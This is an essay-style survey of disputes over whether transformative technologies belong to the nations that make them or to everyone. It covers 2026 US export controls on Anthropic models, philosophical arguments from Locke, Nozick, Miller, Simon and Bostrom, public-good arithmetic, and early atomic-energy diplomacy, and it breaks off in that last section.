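# National and Global Claims to Transformative Technologies

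## What the dispute is about

When people or firms in one country make a powerful technology, two claims to it usually follow. The national claim is that the country where the technology originated should control it and benefit from it first. The global claim is that all countries should govern it together, or at least share its benefits. Governments, companies and scientists have disputed these claims over atomic energy, deep-sea mining, encryption and vaccines, and now do so over artificial intelligence (AI).

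Two officials made the national and global claims in the same week of July 2026. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Commerce Department's export-control office, asked a congressional committee for a larger budget. His written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), described the office's mission as safeguarding "the crown jewels of the American economy". Committee members asked about a June order that had closed two American AI models to foreigners. Kessler replied that it rested on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global 2026). Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai that every nation needs a seat at the table. In the speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity* (Guterres 2026), he asked for open models, affordable computing power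 and training for developing countries.

The two speeches contradict each other less than they seem to. Kessler spoke about who may use a particular model and who decides that. Guterres spoke mostly about who writes the rules and who benefits. Someone could consistently want to stop foreign armies from getting a model that is good at hacking and also want rich countries to pay for data centres in poor ones. In much of the argument over national and global claims, the two sides are likewise addressing different questions.

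### Four questions

At least four questions hide inside "whose technology is it?"

- Who owns it? Ownership is legal title: a patent, a copyright, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model.
- Who controls its use? Control belongs to whoever can permit or forbid, which may be the owner, a regulator or an international body.
- Who gets access? A technology can be legal everywhere and still reach only the people who can pay for it, or whom the seller chooses to serve.
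- Who shares the gains? These include profits and tax revenue, and also things like cheaper electricity or a disease that no longer kills.

Ownership of a technology, control over it, access to it and the gains from it can all fall to different parties at the same time. On 26 June 2026, Anthropic, a private company in San Francisco, owned the AI model Claude Mythos 5, but the US Commerce Department controlled it. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), access went to more than 100 American institutions on a government-approved list, including their foreign employees. A French engineer at one of those institutions could therefore use a model that most Americans could not. The gains went by default to Anthropic's investors and customers. Semafor also reported that advisers to President Trump were considering government stakes in AI companies,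 and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had at first wanted to pass returns from AI on to Americans.

Running the questions together makes weak arguments look stronger than they are. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026) quotes an unnamed official's explanation of the June order to the *New York Post*: "It's America making sure the technology is protected." The official treats a private company's product as America's, and control seems to follow from possession. Kessler argued instead from danger, a reason that would apply just as well to a dangerous model from Canada and would lapse once someone removed the danger. Control justified by possession could continue indefinitely, even if there were no danger.

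### Three makers

Both claims also depend on who made the technology, which phrases like "America made it" or "Britain made it" leave unclear. The maker might be the inventors, who had the idea and got it to work. It might be the firm that employed them, took the financial risk and holds the title. Or it might be the state, which trained the inventors, paid for the earlier research and enforces the contracts.

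These three often have different nationalities. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* pointed out that the June order applied to Anthropic's own staff, many of whom are foreign nationals. For two weeks, some of the people who had built the models needed a licence from the American government to work with them. If inventors count as the makers of a technology, the order kept makers from their own work on behalf of the country credited with making it.

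The London laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, while Google owned the laboratory. AlphaGo is British if its nationality depends on where its inventors worked, but American if it depends on where the owner has its headquarters. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth treated DeepMind as the standard case of a company whose sale a government might later regret, and predicted that politicians would start asking whether to block such sales or even reverse them.

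The state's contribution is the hardest to measure. Hogarth drew on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments have historically paid for long and risky research, which private companies then turned into products. Hogarth added that rich technology companies now pay for more of that research themselves, which weakens the state's claim to have made the technology. Where the public did pay, voters expect something back. The trade scholar Susan Ariel Aaronson wrote in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025) that taxpayers want to fund AI that benefits "the nation, its firms and its people".

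Some contributors fit none of the three descriptions. Hogarth described a 2018 agreement under which Zimbabwe would send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up. CloudWalk would use the faces to improve its recognition software, and Zimbabwe would get to use the software. The Zimbabweans would contribute to the software without having invented it or invested in it. Philosophers disagree about whether inventing, investing or supplying data entitles anyone to anything. But any national claim has to link one of these contributors to a country, and the choice of contributor can change which country that is.

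### Where the words come from

Robert Reich, an American political economist who later became labor secretary, brought the term "techno-nationalism" into the debate as a criticism in a 1987 article in *The Atlantic*. American officials had just objected to a bid by the Japanese company Fujitsu for Fairchild, a pioneering Californian chipmaker, and Fujitsu had withdrawn. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company under French control, so the officials were defending an American technology that a foreign firm owned. Reich thought America's real weakness was its slowness in turning inventions into products, which guarding them from the Japanese did not address.

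Reich later looked for a third position. In an essay that The American Prospect published during the first Bush administration, he contrasted people who feared that foreigners were exploiting American openness with "laissez-faire cosmopolitans", who wanted the government to stay out. He rejected both in favour of an "outward-looking economic nationalism". Reich had earlier made "techno-nationalism" a term of criticism, and critics of the free-trade side now had their own, "techno-globalism". *The Perils of Techno-Globalism*, an essay that Schultz (1996) reposted to an internet mailing list, blamed Reich's writings for greatly strengthening techno-globalism.

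The economists Sylvia Ostry and Richard Nelson used the two terms less polemically in their 1995 book, *Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*. They described governments as techno-nationalist because they wanted advanced industries at home and spent money to get them, and firms as techno-globalist because they spread research, production and alliances across borders. Much of the friction over technology policy in those years came from governments trying to hold on to companies that were no longer national in any simple sense.

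Hogarth's essay applied the idea to AI. He defined "AI nationalism" as a new kind of geopolitics in which governments protect domestic companies, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent because they fear for their economies and armies. He thought this likely and dangerous, and hoped that countries would later come to treat AI as a "global public good". His list of what governments might do ran from paying for research, the most common step, to nationalising companies, the rarest. It did not include forbidding a domestic company to serve foreign customers. Eight years later, the American government was worried about foreigners using AI products, rather than the foreign takeovers that had been the concern in 2018.

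Techno-nationalism and techno-globalism are not quite the same as the national and global claims. Techno-nationalism is a policy of building technology at home and keeping it from rivals because it is a source of national power. A government can follow this policy out of prudence, without believing that it has any special right to the technology. Techno-globalism is even further from the global claim. A company can be fully techno-globalist by selling the same software at full price in 150 countries, without sharing its decisions or profits.

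### Public good, common heritage, export control

Three more terms come up constantly, and people use the first two loosely.

Economists call something a public good if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily withhold it. A global public good has both properties across borders. The eradication of smallpox is a clear example, since it protects people even in countries that paid nothing towards it. Knowledge has the first property but not necessarily the second. A formula works as well for the thousandth user as for the first, but its discoverer can keep it secret or patent it.

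AI is a weaker example of a public good. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut out any customer, and every answer uses chips and electricity that someone else could have used. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, comes closer, although its users still need chips. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes an aim of making AI "an international public good" through a new body in Shanghai. To achieve this, somebody would have to make AI hard to withhold, by publishing models or by paying for access. Aaronson uses the term more narrowly, calling AI a public good when people use it on complex problems that affect a whole society.

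The common heritage of mankind is a legal status that states create by treaty. No state may own a thing with this status, and states must share the benefits of using it. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gave this status to the seabed beyond national waters. A thing can have the status without being a public good, because "public good" describes how a thing behaves, not what states may do with it. The seabed's minerals are not a public good, since a company that takes a lump of manganese leaves less for everyone else. That is a large part of why the sharing rule mattered to countries with no means of mining.

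An export control is a law that requires government permission, usually called a licence, before a good, a piece of software or technical knowledge goes to foreigners. Nothing has to cross a border. Under American rules, passing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". The June order required a licence both for transfers abroad and for deemed exports, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control leaves ownership unchanged, but it moves control to the government and narrows access, and the owner loses sales.

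### Does a country's position follow its rank?

Opinion on whether to share transformative technologies tends to divide by country, and one simple explanation is self-interest. A country that leads in a technology can withhold it to protect a military edge and to gain something to bargain with. Withholding it may also give the country's firms more time before foreign competitors copy them. A country that is behind has nothing to withhold, so it loses nothing by calling for openness and may gain a great deal. If this explanation is right, a country's position should change when its rank does.

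The textile industry is an example of such a change. In the eighteenth century Britain led the world in spinning cotton by machine, and it banned the export of the machines and the emigration of workers who understood them. The United States was far behind and welcomed both. Samuel Slater left England in 1789, having memorized how the machinery worked, and helped set up a successful mill in Rhode Island. By 2026 the United States was issuing similar prohibitions of its own.

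Aaronson's survey of national policies offers some support for this in the case of AI. She found that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies, and that those that have, including the United States, China and the members of the European Union, tend to be wealthy and already strong in AI. But poorer countries may want the same policies and be unable to afford them, which would explain her findings about equally well. Aaronson notes that most countries cannot match what the leaders spend.

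Her survey also suggests that the relevant rank is a country's rank in the particular thing under dispute, since a country can evidently make a national claim to what it has while making a global claim to what it lacks. India and South Africa are not among the leaders in AI, but they have been among the loudest in claiming national control over data. India has called its control of its own data "non-negotiable".

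Leaders do not always gain from exclusion, either. In July 2025 Trump created a programme to sell complete American AI systems to allies. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), thought the June order had made the programme's strategy irrelevant. How much a leader can gain by shutting other countries out depends on what else those countries can buy. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models, especially the open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. He also thought that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to make Washington reconsider. By that reasoning, a country should be more willing to share when its lead is narrow. The Fairchild affair suggests the opposite, since American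 officials became protective just when Japan was catching up.

Countries in the middle do not fit neatly on either side of the dispute. When the June order came, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, which would add Britain to the privileged group rather than abolish the group. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned instead against relying too much on American providers, according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI …* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). That view leads towards Canada making a national claim of its own.

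Rank also cannot explain disagreement within a country. Reich attacked American techno-nationalism from within the United States, and Kessler, an American, had critics in Congress. The hypothesis therefore applies at most to what governments do. It is worth holding only if evidence could count against it, such as a government giving away a secure lead for little in return, or a country still asking for openness after pulling ahead. China's behaviour does not yet test the second possibility, because in 2026 it was promoting open models while behind the United States in the most capable ones.

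## Arguments for the maker and arguments for everyone

A government can make a claim out of self-interest and still be right, so the arguments should be judged separately from the countries that use them. People who side with the maker of a technology appeal to the work and money that went into it, the need to reward invention, the right of nations to live with the results of their own choices, or the need for a responsible guardian. People who side with everyone appeal to inherited knowledge, how often several people make the same discovery, the low cost of sharing existing knowledge, and the risks that outsiders bear. Of the arguments for the maker, only the one about national choices is directly about nations. The others concern inventors, firms or guardians, and need a further argument to support a country's claim.

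### Labour and investment

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic argument for the maker in 1689. He reasoned that people own their labour, so someone who works on a thing that nobody owns mixes that labour into it and comes to own it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Investors get their claim by contract. Inventors sell their title in advance for a salary, and whoever pays the salary takes the risk that nothing will come of the work.

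Locke was writing about acorns and land. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, the American philosopher Nozick (1974) asked whether a private astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Inventions raise the same question of how far ownership extends. The first team to build an AI model that finds software flaws might own that model, the method of training it or, absurdly, every later machine with the same ability.

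Nozick kept a weaker form of Locke's condition, under which taking an unowned thing is legitimate unless it makes others worse off by ending their freedom to use it. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it only on their own terms, because everyone else can still get the chemicals. Patients who cannot afford the drug are no worse off than if the researcher had never made it.

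Patents are a harder case because, although a patent takes nothing from people who would never have had the invention, it does take something from anyone who invents the same thing independently. Nozick concluded that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their own version, though they might have to prove that they had not copied. Few people try to reinvent something they already know about, so independent invention becomes hard to prove, but someone else would probably have come up with the invention eventually. Nozick therefore suggested limiting patents to a rough estimate of the time independent discovery would have taken.

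Other defenders of strong property rights disagreed about both points. According to Reason's *The Patent Question*, the novelist Ayn Rand wanted the first inventor to get an exclusive patent with a definite end date. The economist Murray Rothbard wanted each independent inventor to have a right that would last forever and pass to their heirs. Nozick's position combines Rand's end date with Rothbard's protection for independent inventors.

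A harder case for all of them is an inventor who owns the only device that can destroy an approaching asteroid and refuses to lend it. The website Natural Rights Libertarian presents Nozick's condition as the solution to such cases, but the drug example makes that hard to accept. If the inventor built the device from ordinary materials, refusing to lend it leaves humanity where it would have been without the inventor. The condition helps only if news of the device discouraged others from building their own, which is how Nozick reasoned about patents. Anyone who thinks the inventor must hand it over regardless has to appeal to something besides property, such as a duty of rescue.

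The labour argument therefore supports a limited right. It expires at about the time someone else would have made the discovery, and it never holds against people who make the discovery on their own. A government that relied on it could try for some years to stop foreigners from copying its firms' work, but it would have no grounds to object to a foreign laboratory that made the same discovery independently.

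### Incentives to invent

According to the argument from incentives, the law should let inventors exclude others from their inventions, whether or not they deserve it. Inventions are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. If copiers can sell an invention as soon as it appears, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of copying, and the inventor never recovers the cost of developing it. People then invent less, which eventually leaves everyone poorer, including the copiers.

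This reasoning justifies exclusion only to the extent that exclusion leads to inventions that would not otherwise exist. Suppose an invention earns a steady income and its investors discount future income at 10% a year. The first 20 years, the usual length of a patent, then account for about 85% of the value of an income that lasts forever. Making the patent permanent would raise the investors' reward by less than a fifth but exclude everyone else forever. At a discount rate of 5%, the first 20 years account for only about 62% of the value, so the case for longer rights is stronger when investors are patient or an invention takes decades to pay off. A permanent right can be justified only if the extra reward produces enough new inventions to make up for the permanent exclusion.

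Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI research, doubted that rewards need to be as large as they are. Replying in *Boston Review* to the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's case for an unconditional income for everyone, Simon asked why people would work less if all returns to effort fell to a third. People seem to want income largely to compare well with others, and a uniform cut leaves the comparisons unchanged. This argument is more plausible for salaries than for investment, since a firm that expects to earn 90 from an outlay of 100 won't invest, however its rivals are doing. Simon thought experiment and observation should settle the matter, and economists have since measured how patents and secrecy affect research.

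The incentive argument weakens a nation's claim to keep a technology to itself. Most potential customers for any country's inventions are foreigners, so an export ban shrinks the market and reduces the reward for the next invention. A government may still have other good reasons for a ban.

### What a nation earns by its choices

The British political philosopher David Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, imagined a world in which all nations begin as equals. Because they govern themselves, they make different choices. One pursues economic growth, another protects its environment, and they soon become unequal. To restore equality, somebody would have to keep moving resources from richer nations to poorer ones. Self-government would then lose much of its point, which includes living with the good and bad results of one's choices. Anyone who values self-government therefore has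 a reason to accept unequal results. By the same reasoning, a country that spent decades building up universities and laboratories may keep the resulting lead.

One objection is that a child born in the poorer country chose none of this. Miller replied that nations, unlike families, have no moment of inheritance. A state could tax away all bequests and give every young adult the same sum, but people are born into nations every day, so there is no single date on which to equalize everyone's opportunities. Only a central authority with power over nearly all policy could keep them equal. This is a good reason to think strict global equality is unworkable, but it does not show that the child deserves less. It is also a weak argument against sharing a particular thing, such as a vaccine recipe, which a country can pass on without giving up control of its own policies.

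Critics of national advantage often argue that nationality is "morally arbitrary". Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, separated two meanings of the phrase. It can mean that people did not choose their nationality, or that nationality is irrelevant to how others should treat them. The first does not imply the second. Nobody chooses to be born with a disability, yet nearly everyone thinks a disability is relevant to how much help a person should get. Miller is right that the critics need a further argument, but so does anyone who thinks nationality is relevant.

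Miller's further argument requires that nations can earn a result. Akhtar (2009) reviewed Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice* and set out its two models of collective responsibility. In a like-minded group, people share a purpose, and each acts with the support of the rest. In a cooperative practice, people take part in a common arrangement and benefit from it. Miller thinks nations fit both models, so citizens can be responsible together even for wrongs their nation committed before they were born. If they can share blame in this way, they can presumably share credit.

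Akhtar doubted that the members of a nation are like-minded enough. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argued that a group's shared outlook becomes vaguer as the group grows, until it is too vague to cause anything. *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models* goes further and denies that nations, or anyone else, can strictly speaking have collective responsibility.

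Invention fits the like-minded model badly, since most citizens have never heard of the work going on in their country's laboratories. The cooperative model fits better, because citizens pay for some of that work. In *Distributing Our Technological Inheritance* (Technology Review, 1994), the political economist Gar Alperovitz cited the historian Kenneth Flamm, who estimated that the US government funded 18 of the 25 most significant advances in computing between 1950 and 1962. The government was also the first buyer in most of those cases. American taxpayers of the time had a fair claim to some return, but only as investors, in proportion to what they contributed. Foreigners who contributed can make the same claim.

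As Hogarth noted, companies now pay for more of this research themselves, and by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked. But *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that the machine learning behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. A nation may therefore deserve a share of the inventors' reward as repayment for its support, but this does not make the invention the nation's property.

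### Where Miller would require sharing

Miller's defence of national advantage is weakest for the most powerful technologies, for reasons he gives himself. If self-government is valuable, it is valuable for every nation, so one nation must not make choices that leave others with no real choices of their own. Miller worried less about unequal wealth than about the power it brings. Rich countries can dictate terms because they can more easily walk away from a deal. He even allowed that protecting self-government might justify moving some economic and environmental powers to international bodies.

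The philosopher Nils Holtug tested Miller's view with an invented case in which one society discovers vitamins that extend life to 400 years. It could easily share them, but refuses on the grounds that people elsewhere already live long enough. In *The cosmopolitan strikes back*, Holtug argues more broadly that Miller shows too little concern for the world's worse off, because he requires only that everyone have enough. Miller replied that the vitamins would change what counts as enough in both societies, because the standard for a decent life depends on a shared understanding of what human lives are like, including how long they last. On his view, if refusing to share the vitamins is unjust, that is because people elsewhere would no longer have enough, not because the two societies are unequal.

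Anyone who gives this reply concedes a good deal to the global claim. Miller's theory may require makers to share a technology that transforms what counts as a normal life, but not a slightly better phone. Miller does not say where between the two the duty begins, and a drug that added ten years to life would be a difficult case.

### Safe custody

Some defenders of national control base their case on security and accountability rather than on who earned the technology. They argue that a technology capable of killing many people needs a guardian that can keep it from thieves and hostile armies and must answer to somebody for mistakes. States have police, intelligence services and courts, and democracies have elections. Companies lack most of these, and international bodies have little force of their own. These defenders conclude that the state where the technology appears should hold it,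 at least until there is a better guardian. Kessler defended the June 2026 order on roughly these grounds.

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) argued that national custody of AI can create the rivals it is meant to guard against, because when one country treats AI as a strategic asset, others follow and cooperation shrinks. Military projects also draw money and talent away from medicine and climate science. Frazier proposed that states share AI by default and have to justify withholding it, with exceptions for security. He also proposed that governments put a fixed part of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, into endowments for AI that serves the public.

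A defender of custody can reply that a government can later publish what it has kept secret, but cannot take back what it has published. This is a reason to wait when the possible harm is large and poorly understood. However, waiting also does irreversible harm if the technology would have saved lives in the meantime.

Even a sound argument from custody would support only part of the national claim. It applies to the dangerous parts of a technology, and it favours whichever state would guard them best, which may not be the state where they were invented. It gives nobody a right to the profits. It may also oblige a state to compensate the countries it excludes. Nozick held that people who forbid others a risky activity to protect themselves must compensate them for the disadvantages of the ban. He was writing about individuals, but if the principle holds between states, a country that stops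 others from building reactors or AI models on safety grounds owes them something in return, such as electricity or access to its own models.

### Inherited knowledge

The most direct challenge to the maker's claim is that the maker did so little of the work. Simon started from the gap in income between rich and poor countries. He attributed it mainly to "social capital", mostly stored knowledge, including knowledge of how to organise and govern, and not to laziness. From the size of the gap, he concluded that social capital produces at least about 90% of income in societies like the United States. He regarded this as the joint property of the whole society, so a flat income tax of 90% would be morally defensible. He estimated that even a 70% tax would pay for all American government programmes and leave about $8,000 a year for each inhabitant.

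Alperovitz made the same argument using Bill Gates's fortune. According to the Technology Review essay, Gates's most important technical contribution was rewriting the programming language BASIC for an early home computer. The National Science Foundation had funded BASIC, and the computer itself depended on decades of government-backed research. Alperovitz and Lew Daly generalised this argument in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). As Dollars & Sense's *Unjust Deserts by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly* summarises it, they drew on the economist David Ricardo's idea that some income comes from outside forces rather than its recipient's efforts, and on the view of John Stuart Mill and others that such income should go to society. They added that the more advanced a society is, the more its members depend on knowledge from the past, so the share of wealth that any individual can rightfully claim shrinks as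 knowledge grows.

Simon's 90% estimates how much income would disappear without social capital. By the same method, the living produce 100% of income, because all of it would disappear if they stopped working. The two shares add up to 190%, so the method cannot determine who owns how much when a result needs both inheritance and effort. The estimate still counts against an inventor who claims the whole.

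Critics have also asked who the heirs are. Watson (2009), in a review of *Unjust Deserts*, objected that if past society produced today's wealth, the claim belongs to past society, whose members are dead. He also denied that "society" is a single body that can hold a claim as a person can. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory Of Distributive Justice*, likewise denied that the importance of accumulated knowledge justifies redistribution. Alperovitz and Daly could answer that when the dead leave something to nobody in particular, no living person has a better claim to it than any other. That answer supports everyone's freedom to use old knowledge, which people mostly have already, more strongly than it supports giving everyone a share of what a particular person earns by using it.

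If the argument works at all, it is hard to limit to one country, since algebra and movable type, for example, did not originate in the United States. Alperovitz wrote that what any person, generation "or even nation" adds is minuscule compared with what the past has left. Yet one of his proposals would have the national treasury collect licence fees on expired patents and spend them on citizens or public institutions. Simon also limited his scheme to a single nation and set aside the question of justice between nations. He remarked, however, that exporting knowledge is a fairly cheap way to help poor countries, and that attempts to keep technological advantages at home do not usually succeed for long.

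### Discoveries that several people make

Inventors have often had rivals close behind them. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. In their examples, quoted by Kelly (2010), five men each have a claim to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily. Public-key encryption is a later case of double discovery.

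The sociologist Robert Merton built a theory from such cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. He had argued in a 1961 paper that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, even for the greatest scientists. The Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, shared at least 32 discoveries with others. On this view, a genius makes alone the discoveries that several lesser scientists would together have made a little later.

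If a rival would have succeeded three years later, the inventor's contribution is three years of earlier use, plus any advantages over the rival's version. That contribution may be worth a great deal, as with a vaccine during an epidemic, but it does not support a permanent claim to own the invention.

Lists of multiple discoveries leave out the discoveries that only one person made, so a list of 148 can't show how common the pattern is without a count of the rest. The number also depends on what counts as the same invention, and five steamboats may differ in ways that matter. Merton replied that many single discoveries would have been multiples if other scientists hadn't dropped their projects after seeing the result published. This surely happens, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any single discovery could be explained this way.

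A country's claim to an invention depends partly on where the rival inventors lived. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959, worked for American companies, so the United States would have had the chip even if one of them had not invented it. Frank Whittle developed the jet engine in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany. Neither country could claim that the world would have lacked the jet engine without it, and guarding its own laboratories would not have kept the engine from the other.

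Merton had also described, in 1942, how scientists regard their findings as common property. Discoverers get recognition, perhaps a law or a unit named after them, but no right to decide who may use the result. Merton's reasons were that every finding builds on the work of others and that science advances only if people publish. He saw that this norm conflicts with patents. The norm is incomplete as a moral argument, because a custom among scientists does not bind firms that never accepted it, and recognition does not pay for a factory. It is most persuasive for basic findings, which are cheap to publish and useful to many fields, and less persuasive for an expensive product that one company built.

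### One discovery and five countries

Using knowledge does not use it up, a property economists call non-rivalry. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give academic journals as an example of a "club good", which is non-rival but open only to those its owner admits. A secret or patented discovery is also a club good.

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good it is worth producing. With bread, each buyer compares the cost of another loaf with the benefit to that buyer. Another unit of a public good benefits everyone at once, so the right comparison is with the sum of all the benefits. Production should grow until

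b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

where each b is what one more unit is worth to one of the n users, and c is what that unit costs to make.

Suppose that a discovery would cost 100 and be worth 40 to each of five countries. No country will fund it alone, because that would mean paying 100 for a benefit of 40. Together they would gain 200, so if they split the cost equally, each would pay 20 and end up 20 ahead. Suppose also that two further stages of research would cost 100 each. The second stage is worth 25 to each country, or 125 in total, so it is worth doing. The third is worth 15 to each, or 75 in total, so they should stop after the second.

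The difficulty is agreeing on who pays. If one country refuses to pay for the original discovery, the other four can pay 25 each and still gain 15, while the one that refused gains 40. If two refuse, the remaining three pay about 33 each and gain about 7. If three refuse, the last two would have to pay 50 each for something worth 40, so the project fails and nobody gets the discovery. This could happen because every government would like to be one of the two that pay nothing, so three may refuse.

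One solution is for a single country to pay the 100 and sell access. It gets 40 from its own use and can recover the other 60 by charging each of the other four countries 15. But real countries differ in what they can pay. If the discovery is worth 70, 60, 20 and 10 to the other four, still 160 in total, a seller that must set a single price earns most by charging 60. Two countries buy, and the seller takes in 120. The two poorest go without and lose benefits worth 30, although serving them would cost nothing. If the maker gave the discovery away instead, every country would have it, but the maker would lose 60 and might not pay for the next one.

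The same calculation therefore supports both sides, because the maker has to recover the cost somehow and excluding people who cannot pay is pure waste. Several arrangements address both points at least partly: joint funding in advance, lower prices for poorer countries, or an exclusive right that ends once the maker has earned a reasonable return.

No arrangement is necessary if the discovery is worth 120 to one country, because that country will fund it alone, and the others may benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues call such funders a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. They think great powers might provide some AI safety in this way, but that acting separately could also worsen a race between them.

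All of these sums assume that the discovery is worth as much to each country when the others have it too. This is false for many military discoveries. A method of reading an enemy's messages, for example, is worth little once the enemy knows about it. Blomquist and colleagues describe a related difficulty in AI, where some safety measures involve advancing capabilities, so sharing them may also spread the danger. Non-rivalry is not a reason to share these kinds of knowledge openly.

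Where sharing does no harm, though, even people who put their compatriots first have little reason to refuse. Miller used the example of a missing child to show that people who put their own first still have some duties to strangers. Parents should devote all their time to finding their own child, and nobody owes that much to a stranger's. But anyone with information that might help find the stranger's child should give it to the police at once, since the giver loses almost nothing by sharing knowledge.

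### Those who bear the risk

The last argument for everyone applies only to dangerous technologies:

1. Some technologies could cause a catastrophe far beyond the country that builds them.
2. Most of the people in danger never agreed to it.
3. It is unfair to impose a serious risk on people without their agreement and give them nothing in return.
4. So the people in danger have a claim on the builders.

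The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI that would far exceed human abilities. He thought that since a project to build such a system would endanger everyone, fairness required at least that everyone get a share of the benefits if it went well. His "common good principle" holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought this left room for private profit. A company could keep its profits up to an annual limit, such as a trillion dollars, and promise to distribute anything above that equally to everyone.

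The risk that one country's project imposes on the world differs from the risks people impose on strangers every day. Drivers endanger pedestrians without owing them a share of their wages, but pedestrians often drive or ride in cars themselves, so the risks and benefits roughly balance, and a driver who hits someone can pay damages. Neither is true of a catastrophe that one country inflicts on the world, which might leave nobody to pay damages or receive them.

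That explains why the compensation would have to come out of the gains when things go well, but not how large it should be. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of costing an outsider 1,000 and a 99% chance of success. The outsider breaks even on average with a payment of about 10 if the project succeeds. If success brings 500 for every person on Earth, an equal share would be about 50 times what the risk alone justifies. Bearing risk therefore supports a share that grows with the danger. An equal share needs another argument, such as inherited knowledge or the fact that a given sum does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. The calculation also does not work for people who would not accept a chance of death for any payment.

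People exposed to a risk they did not agree to would want a say in whether the project goes ahead, which is different from a share in the gains. Neighbours of a chemical plant usually get a hearing before it opens but no dividends, while someone who is compensated for a risk may never have had a vote on it. A say seems a more direct answer to the risk than a share because it addresses the missing agreement.

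Philosophers dispute whether outsiders are entitled to one. In the debate over immigration, Arash Abizadeh has argued that states must justify their border controls to foreigners because the controls coerce them. A paper in *Theoria* replies that being subject to coercion does not entitle anyone to democratic justification, and that democracy gives no practical guidance without other values, such as rights. If that is correct, people abroad who face a danger might have a right to protection from it without having a vote. Someone would still have to decide how much protection is enough, and a government that answers only to its own voters has a reason to set it too low for everyone else. International AI governance gives most countries little opportunity to object. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a United Nations report which found that the G7 countries were party to all of the most prominent governance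 efforts, while more than a hundred countries were party to none.

Bostrom's principle specifies who should benefit from superintelligence but not who should make the decisions. A single government could build superintelligence in secret and still satisfy the principle if it then used the result for everyone's benefit. The principle therefore supports a global claim to the gains while allowing national control. It would be hard to enforce, however, because a country that had built superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promise.

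## Atomic energy, 1943 to 1958

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government had to decide whether to share control of the technology, and with whom. Britain and Canada had helped make the bomb and wanted to remain partners. Every other country could claim a say because the bomb endangered it and nobody had a defence. In 1946 the United States reduced the information it shared with Britain and proposed a plan for international ownership, which the Soviet Union rejected. By 1958 the United States was sharing weapon designs with Britain and supplying research reactors to countries that had played no part in making the bomb.

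### A joint project on American terms

The science behind the bomb came from several countries. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. A British committee concluded in 1941 that such a bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the Americans to begin a full-scale programme. Britain was short of resources, so it paused its own work and joined the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner, sending its experts to work on it (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Canada supplied uranium and housed a joint laboratory in Montreal. More uranium came from the Belgian Congo, whose people had no say in the decisions that followed.

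President Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill settled the terms of their atomic cooperation in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. Scientists working on the same problems would share what they knew, but information about building and running large plants would be shared only by special arrangement. Because the United States was paying for most of the production, Britain gave up any commercial advantage after the war beyond what the president considered fair. Canada did not sign, but it got one of the six seats on the committee that oversaw the work.

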